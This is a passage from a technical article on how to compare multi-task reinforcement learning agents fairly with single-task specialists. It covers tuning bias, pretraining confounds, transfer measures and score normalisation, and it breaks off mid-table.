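Part of that difference will be luck. Suppose all five rates are equally good and a specialist's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of five runs will then score about 5.8 points above the true average on each task, which raises the specialists' overall average by the same amount. The multi-task agent's average over ten tasks varies less. If its errors on the tasks are independent, the standard deviation is 1.6 points, and picking the best of five runs adds only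 1.8. Selection alone therefore gives the specialists an advantage of about four points. Retraining with the chosen settings on new seeds, and reporting only those runs, removes this bias.

Tuning can also favour the multi-task agent, especially when its designers spend months on it and copy the specialists' scores from an older paper. Nauman and colleagues used previously published results for competing methods where they could, so the tuning effort behind those scores varied. The comparison with their own specialists is much fairer because both kinds of agent used settings that earlier work had tuned for single-task control, apart from the larger batches in multi-task training. Any advantage from tuning therefore probably went to the specialists.

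Scores copied from other papers can also differ in other ways, such as being based on an older version of the rewards. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 74.5% success on Meta-World's 50 tasks after 300,000 steps per task. It compares its agent, which learns from camera images, with published scores of agents that receive the simulator's state directly. Learning from images is harder, so the comparison is conservative in that respect, but it doesn't control for model size or tuning.

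Giving every method the same settings doesn't solve the problem either. *T3S* (2026), which proposes a method for selecting features and scheduling tasks, uses one learning rate for all methods on MT10 and MT50. A shared rate is easy to check and repeat, but a rate that suits one method may be too high for another. Equal tuning means giving each method an equal chance to find good settings, for instance by trying the same number of settings from equally wide ranges.

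#### The underestimated baseline

The best-known warning about weak baselines in this field concerns optimisers for multi-task training. Many of these change the tasks' gradients before combining them. PCGrad, for example, takes each pair of conflicting gradients and removes from each the part that opposes the other. It turns the earlier gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 1) into (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1), whose average is (0.1, 0.7). A small step in that direction helps both tasks, whereas a step along the plain average, (−0.5, 0.5), harms the first. The drawback is that PCGrad needs a separate gradient calculation for every task.

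*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compares specialised multi-task optimisers with the simplest alternative, which adds up the task losses and follows the gradient of the sum. The researchers stabilised training with standard techniques from single-task work: they stored more past experience, penalised large parameters in the actor, and normalised rewards when using them rather than when storing them. Over ten runs each on MT10 and MT50, none of the specialised optimisers did significantly better than the plain sum. PCGrad's average on MT50 was slightly higher, but a run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the plain sum.

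Earlier papers had found PCGrad clearly better than the plain method. Kurin and colleagues conclude that the literature had consistently underestimated the plain method, and they attribute one especially low published score to missing reward normalisation. They also argue that many specialised optimisers work partly as regularisers, which limit overfitting, so regularisers that need less compute can replace them. However, they reused the MT10 settings on MT50, and they note that more thorough tuning might help some methods. Finding no significant difference over ten runs also doesn't prove that the methods are equal.

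Later work has mostly supported them. McLean and colleagues extended the argument from optimisers to architectures, and Nauman and colleagues suggest that large networks may not need gradient corrections at all. Pu and colleagues tried a gradient correction on eight Atari games but dropped it because it made each training step about 40% slower and helped only on some games. Researchers still propose new optimisers, and *NTKMTL* (2025) tests one on MT10 against several earlier optimisers and plain multi-task agents. A lead over a plain agent is convincing only if that agent uses the improvements from 2022.

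Kurin and colleagues observe that plain joint training did better than separate agents in some papers and worse in others, which they take as a sign that the evaluations were confounded. If stored experience, regularisation or reward normalisation improved the multi-task agent, the evaluator should try the same technique on the single-task agents before attributing the gain to sharing.

### Prior training

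An agent that starts from a pretrained model has knowledge that its count of training steps doesn't reflect. *HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026), a robotics benchmark, shows how large the resulting ambiguity can be. It tested policies that controlled simulated robot hands and were trained by imitation, not by reinforcement learning. The single-task policies used Diffusion Policy, a method that produces actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. On 11 tasks with matched test conditions, they succeeded in 9.9% of episodes. Seven multi-task policies scored between 22.7% and 34.5%, and an eighth scored 9.3%.

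The comparison can't separate the effect of sharing data across tasks from that of pretraining or model size, so Luo and colleagues don't attribute the two- to threefold difference to learning many tasks together. The training budgets also differed. Each specialist had 30,000 updates, while the multi-task policies had between 70,000 and 151,000 spread over 50 tasks. The eighth policy is a variant of one of the other seven, yet it scored no better than the specialists, so details of the training method can matter as much as the number of tasks.

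The missing control is the same pretrained model, fine-tuned on one task at a time. With it, the evaluator can fill in a table like this one, whose figures are invented:

| Starting point | Trained on one task | Trained on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 10% | 12% |
| Pretrained model | 28% | 30% |

Suppose a specialist trained from scratch scores 10%, a pretrained specialist scores 28%, and a pretrained multi-task agent scores 30%. Pretraining then accounts for 18 points of the 20-point gap between the first and last agents, and sharing one model across tasks accounts for 2. If the pretrained specialist had scored 12%, pretraining would account for 2 points and sharing for 18. The usual comparison omits the pretrained specialist, so it can't distinguish these cases.

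When researchers have controlled for the starting point, multi-task policies haven't consistently done better. In *ManiLadder*, both sides began with the same pretrained robot model, and the single-task policies did far better. *ManiLadder* also used imitation learning and different tasks, so its result doesn't imply that single-task policies would do better in *HandsOn*.

In reinforcement learning of language models, researchers usually train the specialists and the multi-task agent from the same base model, so the comparison is already close to matched. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two specialists, a jointly trained model and merged models on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. Merging adds together the parameter changes from each specialist's training, so it relies on the specialists sharing a base model. The differences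 among the approaches were not statistically significant, though the test may have been too small to detect an advantage for joint training.

A comparison between agents with the same base model is still uneven if one gets an extra stage of training. In *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026), the multi-task model first learned from other models' outputs, then began reinforcement learning on all the tasks. It did slightly better than the single-task models on sudoku and the code-breaking game Mastermind, and worse on a telecom task. The extra stage might explain the small gains, but the loss occurred despite it, so the loss is better evidence of interference between tasks.

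Pretraining often covers many tasks, and a specialist fine-tuned from a pretrained model has already benefited from them. Nauman and colleagues found that single-task agents learned new tasks faster when they started from a multi-task agent's parameters than when they started from scratch. Comparing pretrained specialists with a pretrained multi-task agent therefore measures only what sharing a model across tasks adds during fine-tuning. Measuring the value of all the multi-task experience also requires specialists trained from scratch. If fine-tuning 50 specialists takes too much compute, the evaluator can draw ten tasks at random before seeing any results, fine-tune specialists for those, and compare both sides on the same ten.

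## Choose the right comparison for held-out tasks

The multi-task agent and the specialist have both practised the task being scored when it is a training task, but on a held-out task "the single-task agent" can mean a specialist trained on that task or one trained on a different task. Suppose a multi-task agent has never practised pulling a lever and succeeds in 40% of test episodes. A specialist trained on the lever might succeed in 95%, and a specialist trained on opening doors in 2%. The multi-task agent is then 55 percentage points behind or 38 ahead, depending on which specialist the evaluator picked.

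Both comparisons can be useful, and so can three others:

| Compare the multi-task agent with | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A specialist trained on the held-out task | How much performance does a user give up by not training on this task? |
| A specialist trained on another task and tested zero-shot | Does practising many tasks prepare an agent for a new one better than practising a single task? |
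| A fresh agent with the same adaptation budget | Does earlier practice help an agent learn the new task? |
| The base policy | Did reinforcement learning improve or damage what the pretrained policy could already do on the new task? |
| An agent pretrained on many tasks and then fine-tuned in the ordinary way | Does a special method of adaptation work better than simply continuing to train? |

In a zero-shot test, the natural comparisons for the multi-task agent are with the specialists and, if reinforcement learning began from a pretrained model, the base policy. If the multi-task agent can practise the held-out task first, it needs the same adaptation budget as a fresh agent, which starts from random parameters. The rules for matching steps and updates on training tasks also apply here.

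### Two kinds of specialist in drone racing

Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained one policy to race a small drone through gates on a changing set of computer-generated tracks. Each track layout counts as a task. They then tested this generalist on four human-designed tracks that it had never flown, and compared it with four specialists, each trained on one of those tracks. The average lap times in simulation were:

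| Track | Generalist (track held out) | Specialist (trained on the track) | Extra time for the generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.94 s | 2.55 s | 15% |
| BigS | 4.51 s | 4.10 s | 10% |
| Kidney | 3.20 s | 2.34 s | 37% |
| SplitS | 5.14 s | 4.70 s | 9% |

The paper describes the generalist as 14.52% slower, which is the average loss of speed. The average lap took 18% longer, and the Kidney track accounts for about half of the difference.

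The same specialists, however, failed every trial on a test set of 40 unseen tracks, while the generalist succeeded in 69.8%. Green and colleagues found that the specialists had each more or less memorised one flight path. When the researchers added a gate along the path that a Figure8 specialist already flew, the drone cleared the gate and then crashed. A BigS specialist turned the wrong way at the first gate of Kidney, apparently because its own track began with a turn in that direction.

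Specialists that always crash are easy to beat. An earlier method designed for unseen tracks is a more meaningful comparison. It succeeded in only 2.4% of trials, so the generalist's lead is still impressive. However, 31 of the 40 test tracks came from the same generator as the generalist's training tracks, so the test mostly measures performance on new variations of a familiar kind of track.

Which specialist matters to a user depends on whether the user has time to train one. In this study, a full training run took about two hours on one graphics card. A team with a simulated copy of the next track and a few free hours could train a specialist and fly faster laps, but a team that first sees the track on race day would need the generalist.

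### Four measures of transfer

When an agent can practise the held-out task, the evaluator should record its score throughout practice. Let $h_{\text{pre}}(t)$ be the score of the pretrained agent after $t$ steps on the held-out task, $h_{\text{fresh}}(t)$ the score of a fresh agent after the same number of steps, and $B$ the adaptation budget. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) sets out the standard ways to compare the two curves. The last column of the table below applies them to an invented example with a budget of 1 million steps. The pretrained agent starts at 30%, climbs steadily to 80% at 500,000 steps and stays there. The fresh agent climbs steadily from 0% to 90% over the full 1 million steps.

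| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial advantage ("jumpstart") | $h_{\text{pre}}(0) - h_{\text{fresh}}(0)$ | +30 points |
| Final advantage | $h_{\text{pre}}(B) - h_{\text{fresh}}(B)$ | −10 points |
| Steps saved in reaching a threshold $\tau$ | $T_{\text{fresh}}(\tau) - T_{\text{pre}}(\tau)$, where $T(\tau) = \min\{t : h(t) \ge \tau\}$ | 367,000 steps for $\tau = 60\%$ |
| Area between the curves, as an average | $\frac{1}{B}\int_0^B \left[h_{\text{pre}}(t) - h_{\text{fresh}}(t)\right] dt$ | +22.5 points |

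Pretraining helps on three of the measures and hurts on the fourth. Taylor and Stone expected such disagreements and recommended reporting several measures, because none of them fully describes the benefit of transfer.

The initial advantage is the only measure that requires no training on the held-out task, so it can't show whether pretraining helps the agent learn. The final advantage depends on how long the agents train. If the evaluator had stopped at 500,000 steps, the pretrained agent would have led by 35 points instead of trailing by 10. Taylor and Stone define the final advantage by the performance the agents eventually settle at, but note that it can be hard to tell when an agent has stopped improving.

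The number of steps saved depends on the threshold. The pretrained agent never meets a threshold of 85%, while the fresh agent meets it after about 944,000 steps. Plotting the steps needed against a range of thresholds avoids choosing one arbitrarily, although it gives a curve instead of a single number.

The area between the curves covers the whole practice period, but it also depends on the budget. If both agents in the example stayed at their final scores, the fresh agent would overtake the other in total area after 3.25 million steps. Evaluators need regular tests to estimate the area. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) describes testing each policy once before training and again after every 1% of training, with 50 episodes per test, then averaging the scores.

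Some papers condense the curves into a "transfer ratio", but the term has several meanings. The formula in Taylor and Stone's survey divides the area between the curves by the area under the fresh agent's curve, which gives 0.5 in the example. Elsewhere, the survey describes the ratio as the pretrained agent's total reward divided by the fresh agent's, which gives 1.5. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) divides the pretrained agent's final performance by the fresh agent's, which gives 0.89 and suggests that pretraining did harm. A paper that reports a transfer ratio therefore needs to state its formula.

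Even with a stated formula, the ratio depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Taylor and Stone's formula gives a ratio of 1 for their example areas of 1,000 and 500. If a bonus reward in every episode added 500 to both areas, the ratio would fall to 0.5, although neither agent's behaviour had changed.

#### The cost of pretraining

All four measures start counting when practice on the held-out task begins, so they leave out pretraining. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) calls this the weak transfer setting. In the strong transfer setting, the count also includes the time spent on earlier tasks. If the pretrained agent in the example had already trained for 20 million steps, it would have to save 367,000 steps on each of 55 new tasks to make up for them.

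The weak setting is reasonable if someone has already trained the multi-task agent for another purpose. For example, when Green and colleagues fine-tuned their generalist on a single track, it converged in 23.19% of the training iterations that a specialist needed, on average, and reached lower lap times. This saves many iterations for anyone who already has the generalist, but the comparison doesn't count the 500 million steps used to train it.

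### Fresh agents and ordinary fine-tuning

Without an agent trained from scratch for comparison, it is hard to tell transfer from fast learning. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two multi-task agents, MR.Q and Newt. Both learn to predict what will happen next. Newt uses its predictions to plan its actions, while MR.Q uses them only to improve its internal representation of the environment. The researchers trained each agent on 200 simulated tasks for 10 million steps, then fine-tuned it separately on each of 28 held-out tasks for 200,000 steps.

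| Steps on each held-out task | MR.Q | Newt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 200,000 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

MR.Q had the highest average normalised score throughout, and at the end it was ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that MR.Q's representations transfer better to new tasks.

The scores before fine-tuning support that conclusion, though the lead is only 0.04. The later scores are much weaker evidence, because MR.Q may simply learn faster. It was also ahead of Newt for most of the training on the original 200 tasks. If the 10 million steps are a total across tasks, each training task received only 50,000 on average, a quarter of the budget for each held-out task. Both agents could have learned a lot during fine-tuning that did not depend on pretraining.

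Training both agents from scratch on the held-out tasks would distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose that, without pretraining, MR.Q reached 0.58 after 200,000 steps and Newt reached 0.45. Pretraining would then have added 0.04 to MR.Q's final score and 0.10 to Newt's, so Newt would have gained more from transfer despite scoring lower.

*TD-MPC2* (2023), which introduced the method that Newt builds on, included this control. After 20,000 steps on each of ten held-out tasks, the pretrained agent scored twice as high as an agent trained from scratch. This is good evidence that pretraining gives a faster start, but it doesn't show whether the advantage would last. An agent trained from scratch also usually has a low score this early in training, which makes it easier to double.

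Ordinary fine-tuning is the right comparison for meta-reinforcement learning. A meta-learning agent that beats a fresh agent may owe its lead to having practised many tasks, not to its method of adaptation. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, tested this with three meta-learning methods and three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Pretraining | Held-out test | Adaptation budget |
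|---|---|---|---|
| Coinrun, a platform game | up to 10,000 levels | 20 new levels | 2 million steps per level |
| RLBench, a set of robot-arm tasks | 10 tasks | one new task, repeated for five different tasks | practice, with zero, one or two demonstrations |
| Atari | up to 10 games | 5 new games | 100,000 steps per game |

Ordinary fine-tuning matched or beat meta-learning on all three benchmarks. Mandi and colleagues suggest that meta-learning looked strong in earlier work because researchers tested it on variations of the training tasks, such as running backwards instead of forwards. This can't be the whole explanation, since the meta-learning method RL² also failed to improve on new Coinrun levels, which are variations of a single game.

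Pretrained agents had a clear advantage over agents trained from scratch on Coinrun and on RLBench without demonstrations, but on Atari the agents trained from scratch were competitive on all five games. If the study had compared only pretrained agents, readers could have assumed that pretraining helped on Atari too. The Atari agents trained from scratch did have a small advantage because they chose only among the actions that their game uses, whereas the pretrained agents always chose among 18 actions, some of which did nothing in games with fewer controls.

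The starting score also helps show whether an agent's final score came from pretraining or from adapting to the new task. On RLBench, a meta-learning method called PEARL started at the same level as the other pretrained agents but did not improve with practice, so its score came from pretraining. An evaluator who compared only its final score with a fresh agent's could have wrongly credited adaptation.

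The agents in these tests had equal practice but did not use equal computation. The fine-tuned agents updated their networks on the new task, while RL² and PEARL, following their original designs, did not. The study therefore shows which complete method worked better, but RL² or PEARL might have done better if they had also updated their networks. Mandi and colleagues cite evidence that such updates help.

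The results also provide little evidence about very small budgets. The fine-tuned Coinrun agent played 256 copies of a level at once and took 256 steps in each before its first update, a total of 65,536 steps. By then it had started at least 256 episodes, so the ten practice episodes that McLean and colleagues allowed on Meta-World would have ended before this agent's first update.

### Pretrained robots and their base policy

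A pretrained robot policy can often do part of a new task before any reinforcement learning. Suppose it succeeds in 30% of episodes on a held-out task, and in 25% after training on other tasks. Training made the policy worse, but you can only see this by comparing it with the base policy, because it may still look good next to a fresh agent that scores 0%.

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, used the base policy in this way to study how the number of training tasks affects generalisation. They started from π0.5, a pretrained model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Their main experiments used the picking tasks in *MolmoSpaces*, where each task is to pick up one kind of object in one scene. The training sets contained 1, 4, 16, 64 or 144 tasks. Each larger set had as many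 scenes per object as objects, up to 12 objects in 12 scenes each. The researchers chose the tasks so that the base policy's average success rate on each set was about 30%.

They compared three training methods:

- Filtered fine-tuning trains the policy to copy its own successful episodes.
- Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged and trains a critic, which picks the most promising of 32 candidate actions.
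- OGPO trains the policy itself to produce actions that a critic rates highly.

Each result is an average over three seeds, with 32 test episodes per task. On the training tasks, all three methods improved on the base policy, and OGPO did best. In single-task training, it led filtered fine-tuning by 53 points and best-of-N by 26. In multi-task training, it led filtered fine-tuning by 43 to 50 points and best-of-N by 15 to 21. The single-task specialists scored slightly higher on average than the multi-task policies.

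The multi-task policies did better than the specialists on held-out tasks. Specialists made at most modest gains when picking up their usual object in a new scene, and they did worse than the base policy on new objects. With enough training tasks, OGPO and best-of-N outperformed the base policy on both tests, with gains of up to 58 points on new scenes and 39 points on new objects. An evaluator who looked only at training tasks would have preferred the specialists and missed the main benefit of multi-task training.

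#### Which tasks the averages cover

The specialists' small lead on training tasks is harder to interpret when the training set has more than four tasks, because the specialists and the multi-task policies are then averaged over different tasks. The specialists' average comes from four training runs, two on picking up a box and two on picking up a spatula. These are exactly the tasks in the four-task set, so the comparison at that size is fair. The 16-task set adds cups and tissue paper, and the largest set adds mugs, ladles, soap dispensers and other objects.

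Korniak and colleagues balanced the sets by the base policy's success rate, which helps, but two tasks on which the base policy succeeds 30% of the time may not be equally easy to improve. The multi-task policies could have scored lower because of interference or because the added objects were harder. Every larger set contains the original four tasks, so the evaluator can easily check which by scoring each multi-task policy on those four alone and comparing the result with the specialists' average.

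The test on new scenes also changes with the training set, because it uses eight new scenes for each training object. The four-task policies are tested on 16 tasks and the 144-task policies on 96. The test on new objects uses the same 48 tasks for every policy, covering six objects in eight scenes each, so it better measures how generalisation changes with the number of training tasks.

Policies trained on more tasks also collected more episodes. A specialist collected 200, and a 64-task policy collected 12,800. With 144 tasks, OGPO and best-of-N had 15 rounds of practice instead of 10 because their scores were still rising, which brought the total to 43,200. The improvement on new objects could therefore come from the extra episodes instead of the variety.

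A further experiment makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Korniak and colleagues trained policies on one object in up to 16 scenes, or on up to eight objects in one scene each. With eight tasks and the same number of episodes, training on many objects was 9.4 points better on new objects than training on many scenes, but 6.6 points worse on new scenes. Even after training on one object in 16 scenes, OGPO barely beat the base policy on new objects. Training on different objects improved it more, with at most half as many episodes.

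An average over six new objects can also hide a loss on one of them. Performance on forks and knives improved substantially under OGPO once the training set included spatulas, which need a similar grip. On wine bottles, OGPO stayed far below the base policy and reached only 12% with 144 training tasks. Best-of-N, which never changes the policy, reached 44%. Comparing the trained policy with the base policy on each held-out task separately would show that training had damaged a skill the robot already had.

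#### Computation, LIBERO and a reused critic

Korniak and colleagues also report that multi-task training used less computation. With best-of-N and the same amount of practice, 16 specialists took 2.9 times as many gradient steps as one policy trained on all 16 tasks to achieve a similar improvement. Much of the difference follows from the training schedule. Each specialist's critic received 10,000 updates per round and the multi-task critic received 50,000, so the 16 specialists' critics would receive 3.2 times as many updates in total over full runs of equal length. The specialists might have done as well with fewer updates, since additional updates did not always help in a separate test.

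The gains on held-out tasks did not extend to LIBERO, another set of simulated robot tasks. Korniak and colleagues trained on up to 64 of its tasks and tested on 25 others, which often had completely different layouts, movements and goals. On the held-out tasks, filtered fine-tuning did much worse than the base policy, and best-of-N did slightly worse. They did not try OGPO, their strongest method, on LIBERO, so it might have done better. But all the *MolmoSpaces* tasks involve picking something up, and a critic trained on picking up spatulas is plausibly more useful for picking up knives than for an unrelated task.

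The choice of transfer measure can change a practical decision, as one experiment in the same study shows. Korniak and colleagues took a critic trained on 64 tasks and continued training it on new scenes and objects, alongside a fresh critic. The pretrained critic gave a much higher success rate at the start, but its lead disappeared after one round of practice, and from then on it trailed the fresh critic. A user who needs the robot to work immediately is better off with the pretrained critic, while one who has time for several rounds of practice is better off training a fresh one.

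## Score agents by return

Two agents can both open a drawer in every test episode, one in 60 steps and the other in 180. Their success rates are identical, but their returns differ if the reward includes a small penalty for each step. Return can also reflect partial progress and the quality of the movement. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Narendra, Maribjonov et al., 2026) trains robot arms with a reward that adds a bonus for success and credit for progress, then subtracts penalties for large actions, abrupt joint movements, collisions and elapsed time. Because return combines all of these into one number, a low return could mean that the arm failed or that it succeeded slowly after hitting the table.

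### Why raw returns need rescaling

Returns from different tasks are rarely on the same scale. HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, has a success threshold for each task's return. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) gives the thresholds as 12,000 for a reaching task and 700 for a walking task. A gain of 1,200 on the reaching task, a tenth of its threshold, raises a plain average more than going from zero to the success threshold on the walking task.

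The imbalance can be worse in practice. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Curriculum-based Asymmetric Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, trained their agent, CAMRL, on the ten tasks of MT10. Its returns ranged from −50 for reaching to 47,235 for pick and place, which made up 71% of the total. In the same experiment, Soft Modularization got 97% of its total from closing a window, where it scored 37,726 and CAMRL scored 24. Comparing the two agents' raw averages would mostly show which of these two tasks each had learned.

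The usual remedy is to rescale each return between two reference values. If $R_i$ is an agent's mean return on task $i$, its human-normalised and specialist-normalised scores are

$$z_i^{\text{human}} = \frac{R_i - R_i^{\text{random}}}{R_i^{\text{human}} - R_i^{\text{random}}} \qquad\qquad z_i^{\text{spec}} = \frac{R_i - R_i^{\text{random}}}{R_i^{\text{spec}} - R_i^{\text{random}}}$$

Random play scores 0 on both scales, and the human or the specialist scores 1.

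Normalising still leaves the tasks with very different weights. When both sides use the same human references, the random scores cancel out of the difference between their means:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{R_i^{\text{multi}} - R_i^{\text{spec}}}{R_i^{\text{human}} - R_i^{\text{random}}}$$

Each game's weight is therefore one divided by the difference between the human and random scores. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the standard scores for 26 Atari games. In Boxing, random play scores 0.1 and a human scores 12.1. In Private Eye, random play scores 24.9 and a human scores 69,571.3, so one extra point in Boxing counts as much as about 5,800 points in Private Eye.

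Given these weights, ScaleZero's average lead of 0.01 over its Atari specialists means little. That lead adds up to 0.26 over 26 games, which ScaleZero could have gained by scoring about three more points than the specialist in Boxing and matching the specialists in every other game.

*GDI* (2021) points out that the standard human scores are far below those of the best players, so a human-normalized score above 1 doesn't justify calling an agent superhuman. Other reference scores also have problems. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari suite, tried dividing each score by the random agent's, but random play scores almost nothing in Freeway, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 became thousands. The paper also tried using the best and worst of the compared agents as the references, but with only two agents, one gets 1 and the other gets 0, however close their scores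 were.

The evaluator has to publish whichever references they use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which combines scores from many benchmarks in this way, notes that changing the references changes the scale, so averages are directly comparable only if they use the same set.

### Four ways to average

Suppose that the specialists score 100 on task A and 2 on task B, the multi-task agent scores 80 and 6, and random play scores 0 on both. The multi-task agent's specialist-normalised scores are 0.8 and 3. Its average could be any of these:

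| Average | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i z_i$ | 1.9 |
| Median | the middle value, or the mean of the two middle values | 1.9 |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_i z_i\right)^{1/k}$ | 1.55 |
| Mean clipped at 1 | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \min(z_i, 1)$ | 0.9 |

The multi-task agent appears to be 90% better, 55% better or 10% worse than the specialists. Its average raw return is also lower, at 43 against the specialists' 51.

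Most of the disagreement comes from the specialist on task B, whose score of 2 may be weak. Changing only that score changes the averages as follows:

| Specialist's score on task B | Mean | Geometric mean | Mean clipped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.55 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 3.40 | 2.19 | 0.90 |

The multi-task agent behaves identically in every row. A weak specialist in the denominator inflates the score, so an evaluator who undertrains the specialists can make almost any multi-task agent look impressive. If a specialist only matches random play, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. If it does worse than random play, a multi-task agent that beats random play gets a negative score.

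*PaCo* (2022) provides figures that show the effect, although they are success rates, not returns. On MT10, specialists had an average success rate of 61.9% after 2 million steps per task and about 95% after 5 million. PaCo's rate after 2 million steps per task was 85.4%, which is 1.38 times the first specialist figure and 0.90 times the second. The first ratio is the right one for comparing agents after equal training, but only the second compares PaCo with specialists that had nearly mastered their tasks.

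Dividing scores by fixed references makes the comparison less sensitive to a weak specialist. If the highest possible scores in the example were 100 and 10, the multi-task agent would average 0.70 and the specialists 0.60. Halving the weak specialist's score would then raise the multi-task agent's lead from 0.10 to 0.15, whereas the mean of the ratios would rise from 1.9 to 3.4. Fixed references work best when a task has a natural maximum or a success threshold that doesn't depend on any of the agents being compared.

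#### Clipping and the geometric mean

Clipping prevents a very high score on one task from making up for failures on others. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, limits human-normalised scores to between 0 and 1. A mean of scores capped at the specialist's level is suitable for testing whether one agent can replace the specialists, but not for measuring positive transfer, because the cap hides any gain beyond the specialist's score.

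The geometric mean gives a consistent comparison whichever side's scores are in the denominator. If the specialists' scores are divided by the multi-task agent's instead, the result is the reciprocal, 1/1.55 or about 0.65. With the arithmetic mean, the two directions can conflict. If the ratios on two tasks are 0.5 and 2, their arithmetic mean is 1.25 in either direction, so each side appears 25% better than the other.

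The geometric mean's weakness is that a single zero score makes the average zero. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which uses a geometric mean to combine the objectives of a recommendation system, raises scores below 0.0001 to that value before averaging. The choice of floor can affect the average more than differences between agents do. For scores of 0 and 1, a floor of 0.0001 gives a geometric mean of 0.01, and a floor of 0.01 gives 0.1.

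#### Mean and median can disagree

The mean is sensitive to single games. When *The Arcade Learning Environment* compared five learning agents, one had a far higher mean score than the rest, entirely because of the game Zaxxon. The median avoids this problem but ignores much of the variation in scores far from the middle. *The Reactor* (2017) points out that an agent that scores 2,500 on the very hard game Montezuma's Revenge gets the same median as one that scores zero, because both scores are well below the middle. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) adds that designers can raise the median by tuning an agent for the games with scores near it. The interquartile mean is a compromise between the mean and the median.

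ScaleZero's mean and median give opposite results on both Atari and the control tasks. Pu and colleagues attribute its lower median on Atari to a few games that are hard to explore or have unusual mechanics, such as Private Eye. This explanation is doubtful because very low scores on a few games lower the mean, but they lower the median only if those games would otherwise have been in the upper half. That is unlikely for Private Eye, which has a human reference score of almost 70,000.

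ScaleZero has a higher median score than the specialists on the 18 control tasks, but the two medians come from different pairs of tasks. With 18 scores, the median is the average of the ninth and tenth. For the specialists, these are the scores for swinging up a pendulum (865.6) and the harder version of turning an object with a finger (884.5). For ScaleZero, they are the scores for the pendulum (866.0) and walking (908.7). The walking specialist scored higher than ScaleZero, at 954.6.

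Comparing ScaleZero with the specialists task by task gives a more consistent result. Dividing its score on each task by the specialist's gives a mean ratio of 0.99, a geometric mean of 0.99, a median of 0.98 and a clipped mean of 0.96. ScaleZero comes close to the specialists on these tasks but is, if anything, slightly worse. The four averages agree closely because the specialists are all reasonably strong here.

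A single average can't replace the scores on each task. *The Arcade Learning Environment* recommends plotting the fraction of games on which an agent reached each normalised score. For comparing an agent with specialists, it is more useful to plot the ratio of the agent's score to the specialist's on each task, because this shows where the agent does better or worse.

### Reward scale also affects training

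Differences in the scale of returns can harm an agent during training. Many agents learn to predict the return $G$ from each state. If the prediction is $v$, the size of the update is proportional to the error, $G - v$. An error of 10% is 250 points on a task with returns around 2,500 and 1.5 points on a task with returns around 15. If the two tasks share a network, the same percentage error therefore produces an update more than 160 times as large on the first task as on the second.

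One common solution is to clip every reward to between −1 and 1 during training. But this changes what the agent learns to do. If all the rewards are large positive numbers, the agent learns to maximise how often it is rewarded rather than its total reward. Returns also still differ in scale between tasks with frequent rewards and tasks with rare ones.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, normalised the returns instead. Their method, PopArt, keeps a running mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each task and trains the network to predict

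$$\tilde{G}_i = \frac{G_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Whenever $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ change, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer to keep its predictions in the original units the same. The running means varied widely across tasks, exceeding 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never rising above 15 in Bowling.

They trained one agent on 57 Atari games, with and without PopArt. The median human-normalised scores were:

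| Agent | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without clipping or PopArt, the agent learned essentially nothing on at least half of the games. PopArt also gives each game its own output for predicting returns, which adds some capacity, so Hessel and colleagues tested an agent with those extra outputs but without the normalisation. It did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, which is strong evidence that the gain came from the normalisation.

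Specialists avoid mismatched reward scales because each trains on only one task. If the multi-task agent trains on unscaled rewards, $\Delta$ may be negative just because the tasks use different units, even if the skills are compatible. The evaluator should normalise returns when training both the specialists and the multi-task agent, but score them all on the original rewards.

### Two versions of Meta-World's rewards

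Changing a benchmark's rewards can make published results incomparable even when every paper reports success rates. Meta-World's original rewards, V1, were variations on the reward for one pick-and-place task. At some point they were replaced, without clear documentation, by V2, whose rewards have more similar scales. *Meta-World+* (McLean et al.) shows that solving pick and place earns about 1,200 per step under V1 and 10 under V2. A return of 1,500 could therefore come from little more than one step at the goal under V1, but would take at least 150 steps under V2.

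The success condition doesn't depend on the reward, but the agent learns from the reward, so the version still affects its success rate. McLean and colleagues reran three methods on MT10 with both versions:

| Method | Published success rate | Version behind the published result | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
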